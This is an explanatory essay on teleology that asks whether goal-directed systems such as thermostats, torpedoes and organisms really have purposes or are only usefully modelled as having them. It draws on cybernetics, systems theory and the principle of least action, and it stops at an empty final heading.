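# Are goal-directed systems really purposive, or only usefully modelled that way?

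## What are the two questions?

A household thermostat has two ordinary descriptions, one by rule and one by goal. The rule is to switch the heater on if the room is colder than 20 degrees and off otherwise. The goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The first description works forward from the present temperature to what the device does next, while the second works back from an outcome to whatever the device has to do to bring it about.

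Descriptions by goal belong to teleology, the study of ends, functions and purposes. They are common outside engineering too. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, mentions bees that huddle together to keep warm, and donkeys that curl the upper lip to expose an organ that senses pheromones. Tugby points out that many working scientists regard such explanations as indispensable, though students often learn that Descartes and others removed them from science in the early modern period. The thermostat is one of the simplest things to raise an old puzzle about these explanations. Does it really have the purpose of keeping the room warm, or is it only useful to talk as if it did? The puzzle combines a question about models, whether it is useful to describe the thermostat as having a purpose, with a question about the thermostat itself, whether it has one. Much of the dispute is about whether these questions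 can have different answers.

### Two models of one device

A system is whatever part of the world an investigator has chosen to study, in this case the thermostat with its heater and its room. A model is a simplified description that can be used to work out what the system will do. A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends towards some outcome across varying conditions, as the thermostat brings the room back to about 20 degrees after a draught or a cold night. The term leaves open whether the system has a purpose. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it slightly more narrowly. Under that definition, a goal-directed system has to keep intervening to hold a state that would not last by itself. A marble in a bowl would not qualify, because it rolls back to the same spot after every push without doing any work.

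A causal model, such as the thermostat's rule, derives later states or outputs from earlier states and inputs. A finalistic model derives behaviour from a goal, such as a state to reach or a quantity to maximise. Suppose the room is at T degrees, and over the next minute it will warm to T + 0.1 with the heater on or cool to T − 0.1 with it off. In the finalistic model, the heater takes whichever setting will leave the room closer to 20 degrees at the end of that minute. That setting is "on" when T is below 20 and "off" when T is above 20, which is also what the rule gives. At exactly 20, both settings would leave the room equally far from 20 degrees, so the goal doesn't determine a setting, while the rule gives "off".

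The goal and the rule need not always agree. On a colder day the room might lose 0.15 degrees a minute with the heater off and gain only 0.05 with it on. At 20.02 degrees, "on" now serves the goal better, because it leads to 20.07 while "off" leads to 19.87, but the rule still gives "off". A cheap thermostat will follow the rule, and a more elaborate one that allows for the weather may follow the goal. Anyone can find out which kind is installed by tracking the room's temperature with a thermometer. This is the methodological question of which kind of model to use for a system, judged by prediction, simplicity or control.

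Some authors call causal models "deterministic", which can mislead because in physics the word usually rules out chance. In this dispute it means that explanation runs from earlier to later. Causal models can still include chance. In the structural causal models that *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) starts from, each variable's value is a function of other variables and a background input, and every background input has a probability distribution. In the paper's simulated house, something like a coin toss decides the weather, and a one-line rule turns the heater on when the temperature, on the simulation's scale, falls below 0.5. Compagno and Zennaro present that rule as the decision of an agent who wants to avoid the cold. Goal-based descriptions can also include chance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*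 (2024) attributes goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, which are processes with randomness in them.

The same choice of model arises when a person controls the heating. Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, considers a room with four quantities: the weather, the heating, the room temperature and the electricity bill. Physically, the heating can be on or off in either good or bad weather, so four combinations are possible. Suppose the records contain only two, heating on in bad weather and heating off in good. A finalistic model explains the missing combinations by positing someone who wants the room warm but not hot. A causal model can account for the same records by adding one arrow, from the weather to the heating. Compagno doesn't regard the two models as equivalent, because they are answers to different questions. In the causal model, the heating is on because the weather is bad,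 but nothing identifies warmth as the purpose of the heating and the bill as a side effect.

Even after an engineer has settled on the best model of the thermostat for every practical use, one can still ask the metaphysical question, which is whether the thermostat has a purpose regardless of how anyone models it. An investigator may decline to ask this and give only an as-if description, which treats a system as having goals without asserting that it has them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* openly takes this approach. It describes a theorist who studies a robot built by somebody else for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist wants to find out whether the robot can "be consistently interpreted as if it were an agent", and is interested in every interpretation that fits. Several goals could pass that test at once, but it is much less clear that the robot could really have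 all of them, so a list of workable interpretations doesn't seem to answer the metaphysical question.

### Goals without causes from the future

Critics usually object that explaining something by its goal makes the future act on the present. They argue that if the room is not yet at 20 degrees, its being at 20 degrees cannot explain anything that happens now. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events bring themselves about "a species of superstition".

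A finalistic model need not involve any such belief. If the boiler has run out of gas, the thermostat's switch still clicks, but the room never reaches 20 degrees. The goal explains the click even though the room reaching 20 degrees cannot have caused it, because that never happened. Tugby makes a similar argument about a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never gets the chance to cut anything. Tugby concludes that claims about functions are at least partly claims about what a thing can do here and now.

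The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, gives a fuller account of what does the causing. People who jog for their health have come to believe, from past experience, that jogging makes them healthier. The better health lies in the future. The belief, and the idea of better health that goes with it, lie in the present, and these are what get the jogger out of the door. A feedback device has a counterpart in its reference value, the setting on the dial. The device compares what it senses with that setting, and the setting is neither in the future nor outside the mechanism. Compagno's version is shorter: cooked noodles do not turn the stove on, even when someone turns it on in order to cook noodles. Compagno and Zennaro build the point into their mathematics by requiring that a model of an agent's intentions contain no causal loops, so that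 causes still come before their effects. (Some philosophers keep the word "finalistic" for explanations in which the goal itself acts as a cause. In the wider sense, which Compagno also uses, the word carries no such claim.)

Von Glasersfeld thinks goals got a bad name because scientists confused two ideas that had only a word in common. Aristotle had explained a walk by the health it serves, and had also held that the whole world moves towards a highest good. The term "teleology", which Christian Wolff coined in 1728, came to cover both. On von Glasersfeld's view, the highest good can explain nothing, because nobody has experienced it or any steps that led to it, whereas a walker has some experience of health and how to get it. Behaviourist psychologists in the twentieth century then banned purpose and goal-directedness along with the cosmic doctrine. Von Glasersfeld thinks this was a mistake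 even by the standards of their own laboratories, where the equipment counted how often an animal pressed a lever, regardless of how it got there or which paw it used. The systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff had observed that a rat which has learned a maze on foot will swim to the food box if someone floods the maze, reaching the same place with completely different muscle movements.

Von Glasersfeld distinguishes three senses of "teleology". The first, which he rejects, is the pull of a future end on the whole of nature. The second is the action of organisms that repeat what has worked for them before. The third is the search for new causal connections, which aims at more control over experience even though the searcher doesn't yet know what they will find. Rejecting the first sense helps a good deal, but it doesn't settle the metaphysical question, because someone who denies that the universe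 has a purpose can still wonder whether a rat or a thermostat has one.

### Whose purpose?

In one sense the thermostat has a purpose, because somebody designed it to control heating and somebody bought it for that reason. But the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees was the householder's. If the householder turns the dial down to 15, the thermostat will hold the room at 15 just as reliably, and nothing in it will work to restore the old setting.

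The philosopher of biology Nicholson calls this extrinsic purposiveness. A machine works towards an end outside itself and serves the interests of its maker or user. Organisms, Nicholson argues, are intrinsically purposive, meaning that the ends they serve are their own. Heylighen and Joslyn make a similar distinction. Designers give thermostats and automatic pilots their primary goals, while natural selection has made survival the most basic goal of living systems by eliminating those that did not pursue it. But if a goal that a designer builds in belongs to the designer, it is not obvious why a goal that selection builds in should belong to the animal. One reply is that selection, unlike a designer, has no interests for the animal to serve. This rules out selection as the goal's owner but doesn't yet show that the goal belongs to the animal.

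Von Glasersfeld adopts a scheme from the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who sorted purposes by preposition. A purpose *for* a thing exists before the thing does, as when someone tired of buying matches decides to make a cigarette lighter. Once the lighter exists, Pask would add, it has that purpose *in* it. A purpose *of* a thing is part of an observer's description. Archaeologists who dig up an unknown object and find that it makes a flame may conclude that this was its purpose, but they may be wrong about what its makers had in mind. Von Glasersfeld allows biologists to speak of the purpose of an organ in this descriptive sense, as long as they don't come to think that anyone designed the organ.

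None of Pask's prepositions quite captures a purpose that a thing has of its own. Von Glasersfeld comes nearest with his example of a prisoner planning an escape. The prisoner compares each moment with a picture of being free, which he constructed and made his goal himself, whereas a thermostat's goal is set by its user. Gertrudis van de Vijver, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, turned this into a condition: a genuine purposive system has to construct the representation of its purpose itself. Whether that is the right condition is open to argument, but it clarifies what is in dispute. Nobody doubts that thermostats serve people's purposes. The metaphysical question is whether a system also has purposes that would remain if no user, maker or observer had any use for it.

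### Three possible answers

The two questions may be separate, with the metaphysical one beyond the reach of models. According to this separation thesis, answering the methodological question does not settle the metaphysical one. Everyday scientific practice offers some support for it. Navigators steer well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, and no one infers that the sphere exists. Likewise, if scientists leave purposes out of their models by policy, the absence of purposes from those models is no evidence that nature lacks them. As *Projection or encounter* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs his case, the philosopher Hans Jonas held that natural science does reject purposes as a matter of method. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he instead grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of experience as one lives it. Kant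 had earlier treated natural purpose as a principle for guiding inquiry and not as a finding about organisms. The biologist Jacques Monod, who opposed appeals to purpose in science, conceded that one cannot even imagine an experiment that would prove there are no purposes anywhere in nature. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, accepts a similar limit for finalistic models. They can help identify what an action aims at, but a researcher must first decide that the event is an action. If someone applies such a model to a thermostat, it will return room temperature as the intended effect.

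A more optimistic view is that a good enough model answers both questions at once, as happened with temperature. Physicists worked out what temperature amounts to in terms of the motion of particles, and no one now thinks there is a further question of whether hot things are *really* hot. Kertész (2023), in *On the Status of Teleological Discourse*, makes this comparison, along with one to mechanical hardness, and argues that talk of goals may likewise track a real difference between kinds of physical system. A property is still real after it has been identified with an arrangement of simpler parts. Sommerhoff, whose work *A Sharper Image* (2020) summarises, took goal-directedness to be an objective property that one can discover by watching a system over time, without assuming consciousness or hidden mental states. Roughly, what the system does has to match what its surroundings do, in the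 way the goal requires. A thermostat's heater, for example, has to make up for the warmth that leaks out through the walls, whatever the weather. We can measure whether it does, however we choose to describe the system. People do misapply the language of goals, but Kertész regards these as errors that further study can correct, which presupposes that there are facts about which systems have goals.

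The metaphysical question may have no content of its own. Two engineers might agree about everything else concerning the thermostat, including its metal strip, its wiring, the history of its design, and what it will do in any weather and under any tampering, but disagree about whether it really has a purpose. If neither can name anything that would turn out differently depending on who is right, they seem to disagree only about how to use the word "purpose". Compagno took roughly this view in 2023, drawing on Daniel Dennett's idea that one can choose to treat a system as a rational agent in order to predict it. On this view, there is no "real" finality in the world, any more than there is "real" causality, and only data and models matter. The comparison with causality makes the position harder to dismiss as a prejudice against purposes. Investigators can't see causes, so they infer them from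 correlations, with the help of assumptions they bring to the data. Compagno claims that they can infer goals in the same way.

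## Can purpose be defined by observable behaviour or by the modeller's choice?

If the word "purpose" causes the trouble, one remedy is to define it by what an outside observer can check. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. They wanted to make purpose respectable again as a scientific concept and to apply it to animals and machines in the same way. Some systems theorists later treated goals as modelling tools instead, and made no claims about real purposes.

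### The classification of 1943

The essay defines output as any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that modifies the object. A "behavioristic" study examines how output relates to input and ignores what is inside the object. Behaviour is any change of the object relative to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this definition is far too broad to be useful, so they narrow it in steps.

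They first distinguish active from passive behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store that something else filled earlier. A thrown object is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls the energy of the air but does not supply it.

The essay counts active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The essay argues that not all machines meet this definition. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its maker's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards a final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose,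 but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo does meet the definition, and the essay calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

Purposeful behaviour divides again according to feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. The torpedo keeps correcting its course by signals from the ship. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't, because the strike is over before any nerve impulse from the eye could alter it. Rosenblueth and colleagues keep the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback controls. (They also remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which sits awkwardly with the snake. Presumably they mean that the snake needs a signal from the frog before it strikes, though not during the strike.)

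This step had some scientific use. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, move in a very similar way. Their hands look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

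The final division is based on prediction. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because scent gives it information about space but not time.

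A household thermostat, together with its heater, counts as active, teleological and non-predictive, and one that also allows for the weather counts as predictive. But a goal is supposed to be a final condition, and a thermostat never finishes, since the room reaches 20 degrees and then drifts away again. If a clock fails the test for lack of a final condition, a thermostat nearly fails it too. The obvious repair is to allow a goal to be a condition to which the system keeps returning.

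### A discovery or a definition?

In much of their essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to be stipulating what "purposeful" means rather than claiming to have found that torpedoes have purposes. Their definition depends on how someone may interpret the behaviour, and they concede that this definition is vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless". They also concede that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that an investigator could classify behaviour differently, for instance as continuous or discontinuous. By the end, they use "teleological behavior" as a synonym for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. On that definition, a homing torpedo is certainly teleological, but calling it teleological means only that error signals steer it.

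Other passages make a claim about the world. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". On their account, people who decide to drink from a glass select that purpose and not a series of muscle contractions, which follow automatically. They argue that physiologists had made so little progress on voluntary movement because stimulating the motor regions of the brain sets off the output pathways but not a purpose. This may well be right, but it is a hypothesis about what happens inside a person, which the behaviouristic method leaves out.

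So the drinker's purpose is a physiological fact, while the torpedo's is a matter of definition, though both are called "purpose". The link between them is the observation that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, and that no quality had yet been found in one group but not the other. That is a good reason to study both with the same methods, but it doesn't show that the torpedo has anything like the physiological fact that makes the drinker's purpose more than an interpretation.

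The word "intrinsically" makes it easier to confuse goal-directed behaviour with having ends of one's own. In the passage about the gun, it means that reaching the goal is part of how the machine performs, and not just part of how someone uses it. When Nicholson calls organisms intrinsically purposive, he means that the ends they serve are their own. A torpedo can be intrinsically purposeful in the essay's sense even though only the navy wants to sink ships. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this ambiguity to earlier behaviourist philosophy and psychology. Nahas treats the essay as a leading case of an "artifact model" of purpose, in which the likeness between organisms and designed machines is enough to say what purposiveness is.

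Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had rejected purpose because they associated it with causes that come after their effects. Their stipulated definition of teleology in terms of feedback removed that association, which was a clear gain on this point. Under their definition, both teleological and non-teleological systems can be fully deterministic.

### Taylor's objections

By 1950, Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the subject famous. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) found fault with nearly all the definitions in the essay behind the book.

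One objection was that a perfectly static object would "behave" whenever other things moved around it, because it would change relative to its surroundings. This is true but does little harm to the classification, because the first step excludes a static object, which supplies no energy to any output.

The objection to "correlation" is more serious. The essay uses the word only once in defining a goal and never explains it, so Taylor takes it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation between two things. But almost anything that comes to an end does so in some relation to something else. Suppose a clock runs for thirty years and its spring snaps just as a train passes the house. The clock has reached a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with another event, but nobody thinks the clock had been working towards it. Only the phrase "may be interpreted" excludes the case,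 which leaves the interpreter to decide what the definition was supposed to settle.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run might end with contact, an explosion, the torpedo's own destruction and some wreckage on the seabed. People pick out contact with the ship as the goal because they know what torpedoes are for. A partial answer is that the torpedo changes course when the ship turns, whereas the shape of the seabed doesn't affect its course. But a torpedo that homes on propeller noise will follow a decoy that makes the same noise just as faithfully as it follows a ship. Judged by behaviour, its goal is the noise, and hitting the ship is only the navy's goal.

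Goals that don't exist raise a related difficulty. A dog may dig for a bone that someone has already taken away. The dog then has no bone to reach a correlation with, and no bone sends the "signals from the goal" that feedback requires. One could redescribe the goal as the smell of the bone or some state of the dog, but it is more natural to say that the dog is looking for a bone and is mistaken.

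Perhaps the most telling point is in a footnote, where Taylor restates negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a case where the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. As Taylor later pointed out, Stevenson Smith had described many self-correcting systems in 1914 and called them "auto-adjustment", without mentioning purpose. Three years later the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry published almost the same thesis as the cyberneticians, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples, and did speak of purpose. It is hard to identify any fact about such devices that Perry knew and Smith didn't.

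Rosenblueth and Wiener replied within the year, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They described a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls. They said they had chosen words like "purpose" mainly to emphasise that humans, as objects of scientific inquiry, do not differ from machines.

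Someone who wants to predict the next turn of the wheel may not need to know who or what is steering. This answers the methodological question but leaves the metaphysical one open, because even two human drivers can behave alike with different purposes. One might be a murderer and the other a stunt performer who means to brake at the last second, and until then the two cars would follow the same path. A behaviourist can fairly reply that the drivers would act differently later, or if someone interfered. This reply gives a better definition than the essay's, since purpose now depends on what a system would do across many circumstances. It also requires the observer to experiment as well as watch, an idea that William Powers later turned into a test.

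Rosenblueth and Wiener, in turn, fairly complained that Taylor had not said what purpose is. Taylor accepted the criticism and proposed that behaviour is purposive when the agent desires some outcome and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. On this account, observable behaviour is only evidence of a purpose. People don't usually need such evidence to know their own purposes, since someone reaching for a glass, for example, knows they are doing so without watching their hand.

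One weakness of this account is that Taylor allowed beliefs and desires to be tacit. He was willing to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about the chair. But the main evidence for this belief is that he sat down. If sitting down is enough to attribute a belief about a chair, a torpedo's turning towards a ship seems enough to attribute a belief about the ship. Otherwise, Taylor needs to explain what the man has that the torpedo lacks, because calling it "belief" or "desire" only names it.

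Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties but not the fundamental ones, which seems fair. The static object was never a serious problem for the definition. Nor is the clock with the snapped spring, if the definition drops correlation and relies on control by error, because no error signal was guiding the clock towards the train. The problem of saying which goal a machine has is only partly solved, as the decoy shows. Neither side explains why control by error should be called purpose.

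### Carrying out a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas attacked the same gap in 1953, arguing that a servomechanism, a self-correcting machine like the torpedo, carries out a purpose without having one. According to Nahas, the philosophers in the European tradition who criticised cybernetics shared this objection. They held that a goal has to originate in an agent to whom it can be ascribed, and that the cyberneticians had left the agent out.

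The thermostat is a good test of the charge. If the boiler fails in January and the room falls to 5 degrees, the householder is cold and the pipes may burst, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat, which has clicked its switch as it should. The householder can also take it off the wall for the summer, and in October it will be the same thermostat. A mouse would not survive being stopped for a summer. Jonas thought the difference was that a machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep going in order to exist, and so it has needs.

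The charge is convincing about where the household thermostat's purpose comes from, but it less clearly proves that the thermostat has no purpose of its own. An exact copy could fall together by accident in a scrapyard and happen to regulate the temperature of a shed. It would carry out nobody's purpose, since nobody made it or uses it, yet it would do everything the household one does. Whether it has a purpose must then depend on some further condition, such as need. But a need is easy to build in. If the device contains a part that cracks below 5 degrees, it also preserves itself by heating the shed. Either this change gives it a purpose, or survival is not sufficient and the system must in some way feel the need. Defenders of Jonas would probably choose the second option, but then they could not determine which systems qualify from a record of inputs and outputs.

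### Goals for technical reasons

The systems theorist Mihajlo Mesarovic avoided the quarrel by claiming much less. In *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation* (1967), he defined a system as a relation among sets, which is a list, often infinite, of the combinations of values that can occur together. For a heated room, one entry might consist of a rate of heat loss, a heater setting and a temperature. The list isn't much use for prediction without an efficient procedure for working out some of the values from the others. Mesarovic called such a procedure a constructive specification and described two ways to get one.

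In the terminal approach, the modeller sorts the quantities into inputs, which stand for causes, and outputs, which stand for effects, and usually adds a state so that the outputs can be computed step by step. This gives a very general causal model. In the goal-seeking approach, the modeller introduces a goal and describes the behaviour by reference to it, which gives a finalistic model. Mesarovic insisted that the modeller needs the goal-seeking description for "purely technical reasons", not philosophical or conceptual ones, because sometimes it is easy to say what the output achieves but nobody has a usable formula for computing it from the input, even though a state and a formula may exist in principle.

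Mesarovic suggests that a goal-seeking description might be an implicit way of defining a function. Mathematicians often use implicit definitions. For example, "the positive number whose square is 2" identifies a number exactly without giving its decimal expansion, and nobody takes this to mean that the number has a goal.

In this theory, a goal consists of a performance function, a tolerance function and a satisfaction relation. The performance function G assigns a score to each action the system might take. The tolerance function T sets a standard for that score in each circumstance u outside the system's control. The satisfaction relation R specifies which pairs of score and standard are acceptable. An action achieves the goal in circumstance u if the pair (G, T(u)) belongs to R. It satisfies the goal relative to a range of circumstances if it achieves the goal in all of them.

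Suppose a room is at 19.8 degrees. Over the next minute it will lose 0.1 degrees through the walls in light wind or 0.2 in strong wind, and the heater can add 0.3. The score is the distance from 20 degrees at the end of the minute. A score is acceptable if it is no greater than the standard, which is 0.1 in light wind and 0.2 in strong wind. With the heater on, the room ends at 20.0 or 19.9, so the scores are 0 and 0.1, and both are acceptable. With the heater off, it ends at 19.7 or 19.6, and neither score is acceptable. Turning the heater on therefore satisfies the goal in either wind. An action can satisfy the goal without producing the best possible result, as long as the result is good enough.

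Mesarovic defines a feedback goal-seeking system as one that the modeller can split into a process and a decision-maker. The decision-maker takes in the system's input and output and selects an action that satisfies the goal. The process turns that action into the output. Both are mathematical mappings, and the definition requires only that together they reproduce the behaviour of the whole system. The device need not contain a physical component that does the deciding.

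In a simpler, open-loop version, a system is goal-seeking if every input satisfies the goal. As stated, this definition includes every system, because a modeller can give all possible outcomes the same score, set the standard equal to that score, and count a match as acceptable. Even a falling stone would then be goal-seeking and would always achieve its goal. Whether every system also has more interesting goals is a separate mathematical question, with its own proofs. The triviality doesn't harm Mesarovic's project, because a goal that permits everything doesn't help with prediction and no engineer would use it. But it does mean that meeting the definition can't show that a system has a real purpose.

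Mesarovic's remarks on models support the same conclusion. A model is valid for a theory if every statement in the theory is true in the model, and any theory has many valid models. A valid model can still be incorrect, because a statement outside the theory may be true in the model but false of the real subject. The statement that the system has a goal could easily be one of these. If the theory covers only temperatures and heater settings, a model with a goal and a model without one can both be valid, so we can't tell from their validity whether the goal corresponds to something in the room.

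None of this implies that goals are unreal. The technical view doesn't explain why a goal gives a compact description of a thermostat or a rat but an empty one of a stone. The reason may lie in the formulas people happen to have, or in the thermostat and the rat themselves. Someone who uses goals for purely technical reasons doesn't have to find out which.

### The wrong type of model

Other systems theorists thought modellers had less freedom to choose. In *Reflections on Systems and their Models*, Ackoff and Gharajedaghi (1996) sorted both systems and models into four types, according to whether the parts and the whole are purposeful.

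| Type | Parts | Whole | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Not purposeful | Not purposeful | A clock |
| Animate | Not purposeful | Purposeful | An animal |
| Social | Purposeful | Purposeful | A company |
| Ecological | Some purposeful | Not purposeful | The Earth |

Ackoff (2005) later wrote in *Types of Systems and Models of Them* that a modeller can apply any of the four types of model to any of the four types of system, but that using the wrong type is "dysfunctional". The worst damage comes when managers and governments treat a society or a company as a machine or a single organism.

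Ackoff (1999), in *Re-Creating the Corporation*, defines a purposeful system as one that chooses its ends as well as its means. Thermostats and automatic pilots are only "goal seeking", because somebody else programs the outcome into them. A chess computer chooses its moves but not the aim of winning. Ackoff classes plants as deterministic, although they are alive, because they react to their conditions without choosing. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, had placed the thermostat one category lower, as "state-maintaining", because it can react in only one way to a given temperature. There, "goal-seeking" applied to systems such as an electronic rat that tries one direction after another in a maze. Thermostats did not change in kind between 1971 and 1999, so at least some of the boundaries between these categories are conventions.

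The top rung, the purposeful system, looks more like a fact, and in 1971 Ackoff tried to define it by behaviour. On his definition, a purposeful system can produce the same outcome in different ways in the same state, and can also produce different outcomes in that state. People can do this, but a roulette wheel appears to do it too, and the cyberneticians used the wheel as their example of a machine built for purposelessness. Neither the wheel nor a person is ever in exactly the same physical state twice, so that doesn't distinguish them, and if the laws of nature are deterministic, a person in exactly the same state would do the same thing again. The wheel can be excluded by requiring that the different outcomes be chosen, as Ackoff's summary of the scheme does, but the variety of outcomes doesn't show whether the system chose them.

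Ackoff gives an example from Mexico in the 1970s of the harm a mismatched model can do. Poor farmers could sell their small surplus only to the local political boss, who paid very little. The government set up buying stations with a guaranteed higher price and asked the bosses to suggest attendants. The attendants then rejected the farmers' produce as substandard. The farmers had to sell to the boss for even less than before, and the boss sold the same produce to the station at the government price. The planners had treated the attendants as parts of a mechanism and overlooked their own interests.

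Ackoff's story is a good illustration of bad planning, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. The planners' model left out the rule that an attendant who owes the job to the boss will reject produce that the boss can resell. A causal model with that rule would have predicted the fraud without ascribing a purpose to anyone. Thinking about purposes would have given the planners a quick way to guess the rule in advance. That advantage is real and possibly decisive in practice, but it is methodological.

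So "wrong type" could mean that the model gives worse results, or that it misdescribes the system. Ackoff plainly means both. He writes that a model's effectiveness "ultimately depends" on how accurately it represents the system. Yet in 1971 he concedes that systems are partly subjective, because the researcher's interests decide which elements belong to them. An architect may treat a house and its heating as one system, while a heating engineer treats the house as the environment of the heating. Berrisford (2017), in *Ackoff's ideas*, complains that Ackoff later lost sight of this and wrote as if every organisation were a system, whoever was looking at it. The complaint has some force, because if an observer's interests help to fix what the system is, it takes further argument to show that its type is independent of the observer. Ackoff could reply that interests determine where an observer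 draws the boundary, but not whether the people inside it make choices.

The history of factories separates the two meanings of "wrong type" better than the Mexican case does. Early industrialists ran their firms on a machine model, with workers as replaceable parts, and Ackoff acknowledges that within a generation this produced more goods than anyone had expected. The workers had purposes the whole time, and Ackoff notes that the owners knew they were dealing with human beings. But the tasks were simple, other people were waiting for the jobs, and losing one could mean destitution, so the workers' purposes made little difference to what they did on the line. The machine model began to fail later, as workers gained skills, unions and social security. It was the wrong type from the start if "wrong" means misdescribing the workers, but it became the wrong type only as conditions changed if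 "wrong" means giving worse results.

Ackoff connects the two meanings by saying that mismatched models often succeed only briefly. This is a prediction about what tends to happen in the long run, and it may well be true of companies. But it depends on conditions changing so that the neglected purposes start to affect what people do. If that never happens, a model that leaves out purposes could keep working indefinitely for people who have them.

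## Can every system be modelled both with and without goals?

Just as the machine model worked for factory workers, a model with a goal can work for things that presumably have no purposes. Physicists have modelled planets, pendulums and thrown balls this way since the eighteenth century. If such a model fits even a thrown ball, one may fit everything, and then it is hard to say what a good fit proves about a system.

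### The path of a ball

Someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Newton's account of the flight is a causal model. Assuming gravity of 10 metres per second per second and no air resistance, the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, and gravity reduces its upward velocity by 10 metres per second every second. After t seconds the ball is 5t(2 − t) metres above its starting point, and it peaks at 5 metres.

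The finalistic model takes the start and end of the flight as given and compares paths between them. Take the paths y = at(2 − t), where y is the height and a is the peak height in metres. The action of each path is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the 2 seconds. Per kilogram of ball, the kinetic energy contributes (4/3)a² and the potential energy takes away (40/3)a, so the action is (4/3)(a² − 10a). Peaks of 4 and 6 metres both give −32. The lowest value, about −33.3, is at a = 5, which is Newton's path. A higher peak adds potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball must also move faster to be back in time, which raises it. Beyond 5 metres, the added kinetic energy is greater than the added potential energy.

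These paths all have the same general shape, but no other shape would give a lower action. If we add a wobble to Newton's path and keep the ends fixed, the action increases by the kinetic energy the wobble would have on its own, summed over the flight, and that is never negative.

The calculation that makes the ball seem to aim at something also works forwards. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) describes the impression of aiming: the system seems to "choose" its path, as if its final state determined how it got there. But for any two moments one second apart, the height halfway between those moments that makes the action smallest is always 1.25 metres above the average of the two heights. So at half-second intervals, each height is twice the one before it, minus the one before that, minus 2.5 metres. If the first two heights are 0 and 3.75 metres, the next are 5, 3.75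 and 0, which puts the ball back in the hand. A condition on the whole path has become a rule for working out each height from the last two, and with shorter and shorter steps, this rule turns into Newton's law.

### Why the action is not always least

The name "least action" is wrong in general, because the laws of motion require only that the action be stationary. This means that a very small change to the path leaves the action unchanged, to a first approximation. Height is stationary in the same sense at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill and in the middle of a mountain pass.

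A weight on a spring can follow a path that has neither the least action nor the greatest. Suppose the weight takes about 6.3 seconds to go back and forth once, and we compare paths over 4 seconds. Adding a single bulge of height h to the true path lowers the action per kilogram by 0.38h². Adding an upward bulge in the first 2 seconds and a matching downward one in the last 2 raises it by 1.47h². The single bulge lowers the action because it needs little extra speed, while the energy stored in the spring, which is subtracted when calculating the action, grows with the square of the stretch. Over any interval shorter than half a cycle, the true path does have the least action.

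This mattered to the early advocates of the principle because they thought it revealed an economy in nature. Leibniz had held that every fact can be explained both by efficient causes, which push, and by final causes, the ends things serve. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Maupertuis took over Leibniz's theological arguments for a harmony between the two. *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield, 2004) reports that Maupertuis announced a rather obscure form of the principle in 1744, as a claim about minimisation, and that people took this economy as a hint of a proof that God exists. It adds that Euler stated the principle as a precise theorem the same year, and that by 1833 Hamilton was objecting that the quantity supposedly saved "is in fact often lavishly expended".

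The hypothesis that nature economises on action was therefore a claim about purpose that could be contradicted mathematically. In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) argues that the teleological reading failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because of a philosophical argument or an experiment. If that is right, models can sometimes count against a metaphysical claim about purpose, but only if the claim is more specific than "nature aims at something".

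### What physicists and philosophers made of it

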